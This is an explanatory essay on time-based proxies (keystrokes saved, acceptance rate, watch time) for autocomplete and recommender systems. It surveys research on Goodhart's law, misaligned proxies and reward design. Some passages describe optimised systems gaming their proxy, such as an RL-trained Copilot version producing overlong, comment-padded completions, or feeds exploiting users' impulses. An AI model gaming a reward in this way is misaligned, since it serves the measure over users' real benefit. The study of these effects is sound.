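# User time as a proxy for what people want from AI suggestions

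## What suggestion systems measure and what users may want

Autocomplete software proposes words, phrases or code while a person types. Recommender systems choose the videos, posts or products that a person sees next. Engineers build or train both to maximize or minimize some quantity, called the objective. They would like the objective to be the user's benefit, but logs don't record that, so they use a proxy, which is something measurable that usually goes along with it. Time is a common choice. Designers of autocomplete try to shorten the time it takes to write a message, while designers of many recommender systems try to lengthen the time people stay. The system that scores best on time may not be the one its users would choose.

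### A keyboard offers a word

*Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) describes a user study in which people could accept a suggested word by pressing Tab or keep typing. In the paper's example, someone who wants to write "sorry, i'll call later" has typed "sorry, i'll ca", and the keyboard suggests "call".

To decide whether to use a suggestion, a typist has to notice it, read it and judge whether it is the word she had in mind. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, Quinn and Zhai (2016) point out that each of these steps takes effort. This mental effort is usually called cognitive load, and the typist may face it many times in a sentence because the software typically updates its suggestions after each keystroke.

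Kristensson, in *Do you use predictive text?*, gives average times of 0.26 seconds to hit a key on a phone and 0.45 seconds to look at a suggestion and select it. Typing the two missing letters of "call" would take 0.52 seconds, so accepting the word saves the typist 0.07 seconds, or 0.33 seconds if the keyboard also adds the space that follows. But Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, cite evidence that selecting a suggestion can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. In that case, accepting "call" without the space would take longer than typing the two letters. If the keyboard had offered "can" instead, she would have spent time looking at the suggestion without saving any keystrokes.

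The software can record only part of this. It can log each character with its time, the suggestion on screen, and whether the next event was the accepting key or another letter. If the typist presses "l", the log shows one unaccepted suggestion, and the entry looks the same whether she never glanced at it, read it and found it wrong, or read it, found it right and typed the word anyway. In *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, Li and Feit (2025) tracked the eyes of people typing on their own phones and found that 68% of checks of the suggestion list ended without a pick. In 43.6% of cases, people typed the word by hand although their eyes had rested on the correct suggestion. Some typists do this out of habit, or because they prefer to stay in control or avoid an interruption, but an ordinary keystroke log doesn't record those reasons.

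### How the software decides what to show

The suggestion comes from a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. After "sorry, i'll ca", it might give "call" a probability of 0.6 and "can" a probability of 0.1. In the standard design, as Chitnis and colleagues describe it, the system ranks the candidates, then shows the best one only if its probability reaches a fixed confidence threshold. A rule like this for what to suggest and when is called a suggestion policy. Setting the threshold at zero produces always-on suggestions, which appear at every step however unlikely they are to be right.

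Gmail's sentence-completion feature follows the same pattern with whole phrases. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, score each phrase by the logarithm of its probability, adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, long phrases would nearly always score lower than short ones, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. The team chose how often suggestions should appear, then set the threshold to match.

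Designers disagree about how much harm an unwanted suggestion does. The engineers behind Google's short canned email replies, in *Smart Reply* (2016), thought it might be better to show slightly too many, since an unused one did little harm. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say that wrong suggestions in their code editor, Cursor, distract programmers and break their flow. Much of the difference probably comes from how often each system can make suggestions. Smart Reply offers its phrases once per message, while Cursor's model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor.

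Layout matters too. Inline suggestions appear one at a time in the text, just after the insertion point. A suggestion bar is a row of buttons, usually just above a phone's keyboard, and typically holds three words with the most likely in the middle. Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021), in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, note that inline suggestions are more common on desktop computers and bars on mobile devices. A bar gives the system three chances to be right, but the typist has to move her eyes, and then her finger, to the bar. An inline word appears where she may already be looking, so a correct one is easy to check but a wrong one is hard to avoid.

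### The usual measures

Three measures recur in work on text entry. The examples use the 22 characters of "sorry, i'll call later".

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry speed | (characters − 1) ÷ seconds × 60 ÷ 5 | 21 ÷ 7 seconds × 12 = 36 words per minute |
| Keystroke savings | characters supplied by suggestions ÷ characters in the text | 2 ÷ 22 = 9% |
| Acceptance rate | suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |

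Roy and colleagues use the first two formulas. Entry speed counts every five characters as a word, and its formula subtracts one character because timing starts when the first character appears. Their version of keystroke savings leaves out the keypress or tap that accepts the suggestion. If one counts the Tab key, "call" saves one keystroke instead of two. The maximum keystroke savings also depend on how early the right word appears among the suggestions. In an example from Roy and colleagues, suggestions could save at most 17 of the 34 characters (50%) in "the rationale behind the decision", counting the final space.

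Acceptance rate needs the most care, because designers can raise it without making any suggestion better. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes a trial of search suggestions in Google's phone keyboard. With the strictest threshold, the share of suggestions that people clicked rose by 34%, but the keyboard showed only 24% as many suggestions, and total clicks fell by 68%. Changing how suggestions are displayed can also raise the rate. *Smart Paste* (2025) describes a Google tool that suggests adjustments to code after a developer pastes it. Acceptance rose by 30.4% when the tool's designers stopped suggestions from vanishing after a short time. This increase seems to reflect a real benefit, since developers had been losing suggestions they wanted, but designers could not tell the two cases apart from the acceptance rate alone.

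Time saved is how much sooner a user finishes a task with suggestions than without them. It is hard to measure outside a laboratory because users don't write the same message both ways. Engineers can estimate it by multiplying the number of characters supplied by the average typing time per character, then subtracting an allowance for reading the suggestions. The accuracy of the estimate depends on that allowance.

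Recommender systems require another measure, time spent, which is how long a user stays with a service or a single item. The industry uses the term "engagement" for time spent and other recorded behaviour, including clicks and replies.

### Why time, and in which direction

Timestamps are easy to collect without asking users anything, and a second is the same length for every user. Asking people is slower. Chen and colleagues call it expensive and inefficient to test each candidate model on real Gmail users, so they looked for offline measures that would correlate with the live ones. Totals of this kind are also easy to publicize. Chen and colleagues report that Smart Compose saves users more than a billion characters of typing a week. That is less than one character a week for each of the 1.5 billion people who used Gmail, though presumably most of the benefit went to a much smaller group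 who wrote a lot of email.

Time is often a sensible proxy for what users want. Engineers first developed word suggestions for people with disabilities who needed help to communicate, and someone who finds every keystroke laborious mostly wants to finish the sentence sooner. Even a fast typist filling in a dull form is normally better off with the quicker system.

Recommender systems, like autocomplete, start with a large set of possibilities and use a model to rank them. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the usual two-stage architecture. The largest catalogues hold hundreds of millions of items, too many to score individually for each request, so the first stage retrieves a manageable set of candidates and the second ranks them. For the ranking, designers came to prefer behavioural data over ratings because it is far more plentiful, avoids differences in how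 people use rating scales, and reflects what people do rather than what they say. Many platforms settled on time as the signal, including YouTube, which moved from clicks to watch time around 2011–2012. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of testing recommenders also treats what users do as the ground truth for how satisfied they are.

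Systems that suggest text for messages treat less user time as better, while feeds treat more as better. This is because the writer of a message has already decided what she wants to end up with, so saving time gets her the same message sooner. A feed has no finished product. Using it consists of spending time on it, and an extra half hour may be the best or the worst part of someone's evening. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in a mathematical model that longer sessions do indicate happier users if impulse plays no part in the decision to stay. Whether session length is a good measure of what users want therefore depends on whether that condition holds.

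### Three meanings of "what users want"

Kleinberg and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a party where a guest empties a bowl of potato chips and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. A host who refills it relies on revealed preference, which is what a person's actions suggest they want. Acceptance rates and viewing times measure revealed preference.

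Stated preference is what a person says when asked, in a survey or through a settings page. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the declared interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had listed, but shuffling the lists among readers still produced a match 62% of the time. Of all the categories a reader had either listed or clicked heavily, an average of 23% were both, compared with 16% for the shuffled lists. Stated interests therefore carry some information about clicks, but not much.

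The third sense is considered preference, or what a person endorses on reflection, which may differ from both their behaviour and their first answer. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, call these preferences "reflective" and argue that people cannot report them on demand, because they emerge as someone weighs their goals against how they spend their time. Compass is a browser extension that prompts viewers of YouTube's short videos to do this while they watch. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who received the prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative themselves. The sample is tiny, but the difference suggests that a service that doesn't prompt people for their considered preferences will collect hardly any.

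For the keyboard, the three senses of "want" can give different answers. The typist may accept few suggestions, say that she likes having them, and decide after a week without them that she writes better alone. Even her behaviour is ambiguous, since she may ignore nearly every suggestion yet never switch the feature off. A designer's promise to give users what they want is vague until the designer chooses one of these senses, and the choice can determine which system is judged better. Quinn and Zhai's participants, for example, preferred the more assertive suggestions although these slowed them down. Reflective preferences do not automatically take priority either. Kleinberg and colleagues count the patient, forward-looking self's wishes as the person's actual preferences, but they present this as a perspective they adopt, and someone who enjoys an idle hour of videos might reasonably object.

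### From a measure to a target

Once designers have chosen a proxy, they can train the system on it as well as track it. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a formula assigns the outcome a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to increase the average reward. Engineers build their view of what users want into that formula.

Jackson and colleagues give an example for Cursor. Suppose the editor should show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The engineers assign a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. The system thus learns the threshold without anyone programming it in directly. Using a more elaborate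 reward, the company trained a model that makes 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions is therefore almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement is that programmers are interrupted less often.

That is a good result, but it depends on acceptance remaining as good a sign of usefulness as it was before. In the simple version of the reward, the system receives the same 0.75 whether a programmer keeps an accepted suggestion or deletes it a minute later. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: when people turn a measure into a target, it becomes a worse measure. Acceptance and usefulness may go together among the suggestions a system made before tuning, but tuning favours whatever raises acceptance, including suggestions that programmers accept but don't find useful.

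According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which developers said did not reflect their needs. GitHub therefore also began to optimise for the number of characters that developers accept and keep. But an early version trained by reinforcement learning produced overlong completions with too many comments, so the engineers added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. GitHub now uses several measures together, and before releasing a model it has developers try it alongside others in their own work and report on readability, trust and "taste".

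## Theory: when optimising a partial measure makes users worse off

GitHub's engineers had to keep extending their measure for Copilot because each version left out something that developers cared about. To see when such an omission matters, it helps to write a user's benefit from a suggestion policy as a sum:

benefit = time saved − interruptions + relief from effort + control + quality of the result

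Each term is measured in seconds, as the amount of time the user would trade for it. A typist who would spend up to two more seconds on a message to avoid 20 interruptions treats each interruption as equivalent to losing 0.1 seconds. This excludes the time she takes to read the suggestions, which is already subtracted from the time saved. A designer who makes time saved the objective keeps the first term and ignores the others.

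Ignoring a term does no harm if it is the same under every policy, or if it always rises when time saved rises. Otherwise the designer may choose the wrong policy, and the mistake can go in either direction.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a designer can choose among three policies: never show suggestions, show only those that pass a confidence threshold ("gated"), or always show them ("always-on"). The first user is a fast typist who finds suggestions mildly distracting.

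| Policy | Time saved (s) | Interruptions | Cost at 0.1 s each | Benefit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated | 4 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Always | 6 | 60 | 6 | 0 |

Always-on suggestions save the most time, but the typist is best off with the gated policy, and always-on suggestions leave her no better off than having none. Moving from gated to always-on saves two more seconds but adds 50 interruptions, so it only benefits someone who minds each interruption less than losing 0.04 seconds. The gated policy is best for anyone who minds an interruption as much as losing between 0.04 and 0.4 seconds. Because that range is tenfold, the designer needs only a rough estimate of how much users mind interruptions.

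The second user finds typing and spelling laborious, and would rather pick words from a list even if it takes longer.

| Policy | Time saved (s) | Relief from effort (s) | Benefit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Always | −5 | 8 | 3 |

A designer who looked only at time would remove the suggestions, even though this user wants them at every step. The user would still want them at every step if the relief were worth only two thirds of the figures in the table.

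Each user is three seconds worse off than under her best policy. The first gets too many suggestions and the second too few, so showing everyone fewer suggestions would help the first and hurt the second.

Choosing the policy that saves the most time can't leave a user worse off by more than the difference in the ignored terms between that policy and the user's favourite. This is because it saves at least as much time as the favourite does. For the fast typist, the ignored terms are worth −1 second under the gated policy and −6 under always-on. Always-on saves two more seconds, which reduces the five-second difference to a net loss of three. If a designer has good reason to believe that the ignored terms never differ by more than half a second per message, choosing on time alone leaves the user at most half a second worse off.

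### Competition for a limited resource

With three policies, a designer could let people try them all. Systems that learn from data search far more policies, and it matters what happens to the ignored terms as the search continues. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this in a general model. They describe the state of the world as a list of attributes, and a person is better off with more of any of them. The attributes draw on a shared resource, which limits how much of them a person can have overall. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step to maximise that proxy.

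If this process converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. While an attribute is above that value, the system can reduce it and use the freed resource to raise the score. The lowest possible value may still be tolerable.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The benefit is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Well-being is the hardest to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, the benefit rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes.

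Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, and that the system raises the first two in equal steps while using the whole budget.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the benefit to users, because they start with plenty of diversity and little engagement of any quality. But the last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and reduces the benefit by almost 2.

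Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the stronger result that, under two conditions, the benefit eventually falls below any given level. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. The typical reason is diminishing returns, meaning that the more there is of an attribute, the less benefit a further unit of the resource adds. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to get very bad before it reaches its minimum. In the table, the attributes stop at zero, so the loss is limited. When both conditions hold, the result holds whichever attributes the designer chose and whatever route the system takes. The first condition is also necessary, because without it one can construct a partial proxy that a system could maximise while the benefit keeps returning to an acceptable level.

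The paper proposes two remedies. One is to freeze the attributes outside the proxy. If they can't change, and the proxy matches the person's preferences over the remaining attributes, every gain in the proxy is a gain for the person. But the system then has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. The team behind Gmail's Smart Compose did this for one attribute by fixing how often suggestions should appear before setting the confidence threshold.

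The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy, as GitHub did when it added a penalty for unnecessary comments. At each point the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the benefit gained per unit of resource. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level, and it starts at 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so the designers' initial choice of proxy was right. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. Revising the proxy guarantees improvement only if the system never wastes the resource and changes the attributes slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. If the system might sharply reduce diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once.

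Designers can in theory reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies. At each step, they would put only the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy and freeze the rest. They would need to meet the assumptions of both remedies and know how much people care about the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure.

### Counting choices without weighing them

A proxy can also mislead when it leaves out how much users value what they choose. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show this for users who always pick what is best for them. In their model, a platform offers two items at a time, and the user takes the one she values more, or neither. Popular items are moderately good for everyone. Niche items are very good for a few people and slightly bad for the rest. Engagement is the number of times a user picks an item.

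If enthusiasts for niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing only popular items forever. It could instead start by showing one item of each kind, watch what the user picks, and drop the niche items if she doesn't seem to be an enthusiast. For a platform that gives considerable weight to the future, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total benefit by 53.4%. Even for a platform that gives no weight to the future, it raises benefit by 29.3%, while lowering engagement by 10.6%.

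The asymmetry arises because engagement has a ceiling. With two popular items on offer, users in the model already pick something about 84% of the time. Niche items can raise that to 100% at most, however much enthusiasts enjoy them. Much of the gain comes from the model's assumption that enthusiasts value niche items more the rarer they are. If enthusiasts make up 1% of users, they value a niche item at 99, compared with 1 for a popular item. But Besbes and colleagues also did calculations with other distributions of value, and a little exploration still improved users' benefit substantially and reduced engagement only very slightly.

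Acceptance rates for text suggestions have the same weakness. An accepted word counts once whether it saved the typist two letters or supplied a spelling she couldn't remember.

### A user in two minds

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, who told the story of the party and the potato chips, the trouble comes from inside the user. She has a reflective system, whose judgement of a session counts as her actual preference, and an impulsive one that simply reaches for the next item. Four numbers describe her situation:

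- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive system, which then moves on to the next one without reflection. The authors call this "moreishness".

The session has two phases. The reflective system wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive system adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, and each costs the user W because she could be doing something else. Adding up the phases gives:

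session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform observes only the first quantity. With W = 1, the following invented cases show how little that reveals about the second.

| Content | v | q | p | Session length (items) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
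| More moreish | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

Each change roughly doubles session length, but only one makes the user better off. If moreishness rises slightly further, past 0.91, a visit has negative net value. The user foresees this through her reflective system and stops coming. The platform would see engagement climb steadily to 20 items and then drop to zero when she quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero net value.

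Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case the early increases do help the user. If v = 2 + p and the other numbers stay at their starting values, her best outcome is a session of about 12 items, with a net value of 14.7. The longest sessions run to almost 30 items and are worth nothing to her.

In the paper's model, the content with the longest sessions can differ from the best content in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds the reflective system's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The padded content in the table is of the second kind, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. So even without impulse, session length is a good measure only if the value per item stays roughly constant.

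If both conditions hold, maximising engagement is nearly harmless, and the paper puts a bound on the loss. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.1, the value of an item stays within 0.05 of 2, and the ideal session is 10 items long, the user loses at most about 1.2 out of a net value of roughly 10. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and the opposite kind to junk food.

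In an extension of the model, the user chooses among several recommendations at each step. A longer list gives her reflective system better options, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will trigger her impulsive system. The list that maximises engagement is therefore usually longer than the one that is best for her, although it can be shorter.

The model assumes that each item is drawn independently from a fixed mix, and that the user can accurately predict what a visit will be worth. The second assumption makes the results look better for users, because someone who underestimates her own impulsiveness would keep visiting even though the visits made her worse off.

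### Steering the system from the user's side

A user who knows that her impulses conflict with her considered preferences might try to retrain the system by refusing what tempts her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead she has to look for this to benefit her. In the model, the user's reflective side decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and her impulsive side decides for how long. In one example, someone at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. A system that maximises listening time will keep playing those songs unless the user refuses them often enough.

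Let r(a) be what she gains from the tempting item and r(b) the larger gain from the one she really wants. Refusing costs her r(a) now and brings her r(b) from the next step on. This is worthwhile only if her horizon, roughly the number of interactions she takes into account, exceeds

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she has to look more than five interactions ahead to steer the system. This threshold rises to 10 if the singer is worth 9 and falls to 1.25 if the singer is worth only 2. Steering takes more patience when the tempting item is closer in value to the one she prefers. Users who look further ahead than the threshold lose only a fixed amount while they train the system. Those with shorter horizons accept the tempting item every time, and their losses grow with use.

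The threshold applies when other users' tastes have made the tempting item the default. If enough people share her preference for calm music, the system will offer it without her having to be so patient.

Users can steer recommendations more easily when they have a signal that takes a little effort to send. Suppose the service adds a "not interested" button that takes 1 unit of effort to press. If the user listens to the singer's songs for twice as long as calm music, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The button lets her show what she wants without giving up everything she would have gained from listening.

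Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that their aims don't change during a session and that the system already knows how they behave. A real system takes time to learn users' behaviour, so they probably need more patience than the formula suggests. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that charges by use, where an engineer who wants a quick answer would have to turn down the longer conversations that earn the company more.

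Users can also steer one another's recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. The paper models a recommender that infers each person's tastes partly from those of others, and so overlooks a minority with unusual tastes. If enough mainstream users deliberately engage with a niche item, the minority gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. This engagement has to be strong enough for the system to detect, but not so strong that it misclassifies the participants as members of the minority.

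Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that platforms can't spare users this work by collecting more data. "Functional misalignment" is a mismatch between predicting what people do, which the systems do very well, and serving the goals behind the predictions. Lerman gives three causes. First, quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict and dominate what a system learns. Second, the system's recommendations shape the behaviour it learns from next. Third, across millions of users, these loops can amplify hostility and make popularity depend on early luck. A more accurate system with the same objective may therefore make matters worse.

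Lerman's argument is conceptual, not a theorem, and its claims about society at large depend on the measured effects of engagement ranking, which a later section covers. Its narrower point about data fits the table of sessions above. A platform that observed a million sessions of 20 items would learn their length very precisely, but not whether they were worth 20 or 4. Kleinberg and colleagues think other behaviour could help, such as how many people keep coming back. Lerman's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of behavioural data.

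### When optimising the proxy helps

In most of these models, optimising the proxy helps users at first. The benefit in the four-attribute example rises from 16 to 20 before it falls, and the fast typist gains three seconds when the designer introduces gated suggestions to save her time. Designers can serve users well without measuring everything users care about if they stop optimising early enough or if their proxy stays close to what users want.

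In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy ends up lowering the true reward. They created small simulated decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid, and drew a true reward at random for each. They then trained the system on proxies that differed from the true reward to varying degrees, gradually increasing how hard it optimised. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended up below its peak. This figure doesn't estimate the risk for keyboards or feeds, because nobody chooses their proxies at random, but it does show that a flawed proxy often causes no decline. They also devised a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline but gives up some reward that further training might have brought.

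El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the danger of optimising a proxy further depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between the proxy and the goal, meaning how often extreme gaps occur. If large gaps are very rare, the best-scoring policy out of thousands probably scores well because it is good, but if they are fairly common, the proxy probably overrates it. Further optimisation can then be useless or even harmful.

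This suggests that autocomplete is a safer case than a feed. A keyboard can interrupt a typist at most about once per keystroke, which limits how much time saved can differ from her benefit in any one message, while a session with a feed can last for hours. Still, even a limited gap led to the wrong choice for both users in the invented examples.

Checking the proxy against past data isn't enough to show that optimising it will help users. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the proxy is a weighted average of how acceptable an output really is and a spurious component. The paper constructs a case in which the proxy looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of outputs that people find acceptable.

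*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most general version of the reply, which it calls "Goldilocks' law". In its model, a system maximises a proxy but is penalised for moving away from a baseline policy. The paper proves that, however little information about people's preferences the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to some degree, beats the baseline. The only substantial condition is that the baseline options aren't all equally good. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not whether time saved is one or how hard to optimise it.

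### Which assumptions real systems meet

Each of these results depends on assumptions that suit some products better than others.

| Assumption | Used by | Autocomplete | Recommender systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored attributes compete with the proxy for a fixed resource | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Yes, for attention and screen space | Yes, for attention and places in the feed |
| An ignored attribute can get extremely bad | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Rarely, since users can switch suggestions off | Possibly, for slow harms that users don't notice in time to leave |
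| The measure counts choices equally, and a few users gain far more than others | Besbes and colleagues | Yes, for acceptance rate | Yes, for clicks; less so for viewing time |
| Impulse can prolong use | Kleinberg and colleagues | Hardly, since the message comes to an end | Plausible, especially with autoplay |
| Users foresee what a visit will be worth | Kleinberg and colleagues | Not relevant | Doubtful |
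| The system responds to an individual's refusals | Shirali | Only if it adapts to each user | Usually |
| Optimisation stays close to a baseline policy | Marklund and colleagues | Often, where designers cap how many suggestions appear | Depends on the platform, and harder to maintain with repeated retraining |

The most alarming theorem, that benefit falls without limit, applies least well to text suggestions, because the confidence threshold can't go below zero and users who hate the result can turn the feature off. It applies better to feeds, although people can leave those too.

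The omitted-terms account requires much less. Choosing by time saved gives the wrong policy whenever another policy's advantage on the ignored terms outweighs its disadvantage on time. Whether that happens with a real keyboard depends on things such as how bad an interruption is for the user, which was assumed in the invented examples. Engineers who train autocomplete with a reward based on typing time face the same problem, because they can add a penalty for each suggestion shown but have to decide how large it should be.

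## Simulated users: training autocomplete to save typing time

Chitnis and colleagues tried to measure the right penalty. They trained autocomplete policies on simulated users, using a reward based on typing time that included the effort of handling suggestions, and then timed nine people to see how long suggestions delayed them. The delays were so short that the fastest policy for a simulated user was to always show suggestions. Since the team believed that real users don't want that, they concluded that users must care about something besides speed. They may well be right, but their experiment supports the conclusion less than it first seems to.

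### Putting effort into the reward

A suggestion saves time only if the user accepts it, but looking at it and reading it cost her time either way. Chitnis and colleagues assume that every character takes equally long to write and equally long to read, so

time gained = length × accepted × writing time − length × reading time − eye-movement time

Here "length" is the number of characters the suggestion would add, and "accepted" is 1 if the user takes it and 0 if she doesn't. Dividing everything by the time it takes to write one character gives the reward:

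reward = length × (accepted − α) − β

The number α is the time to read a character divided by the time to write one, and β is the eye-movement time divided by that same writing time. A reward of 1 means the user has saved the time it takes to write one character. If the system shows nothing, the reward is 0.

The team based the values on a product it had in mind, which would pick up handwriting from the electrical activity of a person's muscles. In Meta's internal data, people took 521 milliseconds to write a character this way and 40 to read one. For the eye movement, the team allowed 60 milliseconds, enough for two saccades, the quick jumps that eyes make in reading. This gives α = 40/521 ≈ 0.077 and β = 60/521 ≈ 0.115.

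Suppose a typist has entered "sorry, i'll ca" and sees the suggestion "call". If she accepts the two missing letters, the reward is 2 × (1 − 0.077) − 0.115 = 1.73, or about 900 milliseconds saved. If she wanted "can", the reward is −2 × 0.077 − 0.115 = −0.27, or 140 milliseconds lost.

The formula doesn't count the time it takes to accept a suggestion. On a keyboard, pressing Tab takes about as long as typing a letter, and counting it would cut the reward for "call" from 1.73 to 0.73.

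### When it pays to wait

A simple system judges each suggestion by its immediate reward, but one that plans ahead can wait for the user to type another letter and then make a better suggestion. In reinforcement learning, a number called the discount factor controls how much later rewards count. At 0, only the next reward counts, and at 1, all future rewards count in full.

Chitnis and colleagues compare the two kinds of system when a user has typed "th" and has two letters left, with "this" and "they" equally likely to be the intended word. As they describe the language model, its guess at this point would always be wrong, but their algebra gives it an even chance of being right. The calculation here follows the algebra.

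Showing a word now earns 2(1 − α) − β if it is right and −2α − β if it is wrong, an average of 1 − 2α − β. A one-step system shows the word whenever this average is positive. A planning system also includes the reward available after a wrong guess. Once the user types the third letter, which identifies the word, the system can still offer the last letter for a reward of 1 − α − β. Since this happens half the time, showing a word now is worth 1.5 − 2.5α − 1.5β in total. Waiting earns nothing at first and then a guaranteed 1 − α − β.

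| α | Show now: immediate reward | Show now: total reward | Wait: total reward | One-step system | Planning system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077 | 0.73 | 1.14 | 0.81 | Shows | Shows |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.48 | Shows | Waits |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.38 | Waits | Waits |

With β at 0.115, planning changes the decision only if α is between 0.295 and 0.442. That would mean reading a letter takes about 154 to 230 milliseconds, but the team estimated 40. They repeated the comparison on a computer, using the 500 most likely words from their language model. The two systems differed most when α was between 0.3 and 0.4, and even then they made different decisions in only about 2% of situations.

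### Learned policies against a fixed threshold

The team needed a user who could type thousands of sentences, so they simulated an idealised one who makes no typing errors. She sets out to write a sentence of up to ten words, taken from a collection of text messages or from Reddit. Whenever a suggestion matches what comes next, she accepts it. Otherwise, she types the next letter.

The team trained policies with three reinforcement learning methods and compared them with a fixed confidence threshold, which worked best at 0.3. The best learned policy, trained with a method called IQL, earned an average reward of 9.37 per sentence, compared with 9.27 for the threshold. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 0.2, so the difference isn't significant, and even at face value it amounts to only about 50 milliseconds per sentence. IQL learned from 5,000 recorded episodes in which the threshold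 rule made nearly all the decisions, which may have limited its chances of finding a very different policy.

Another method, PPO, saved the user the most characters but earned a lower reward because it also made more wrong suggestions. A team that tracked only keystroke savings would have preferred it. The researchers think PPO fell behind because, unlike IQL and the threshold rule, it didn't have access to the language model's probabilities.

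They also raised α to 0.4, where planning should help according to their theory. After long training, PPO earned 3.14 when it planned ahead and 2.65 when it didn't. The theory was correct about the direction of the effect, but the effect took a simulated user who reads more than five times as slowly as the team had estimated. Both versions still did worse than the threshold rule, which the team had retuned to 0.7.

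A short calculation suggests why learning added so little. Suppose three letters of a word remain and the system's guess has probability p of being right. With the original costs, showing it brings a positive immediate reward if p exceeds 11.5%. But if the next letter will reveal whether the guess was right, the system could offer the same word one letter later at no risk. Showing it now is then better only if

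p(1 − α) > (1 − p)(3α + β)

which requires p to exceed 27%. This is close to the threshold of 0.3 that the team found by trial. When engineers choose a threshold by the total reward over whole sentences, they are already building in most of the patience that a planning system could learn.

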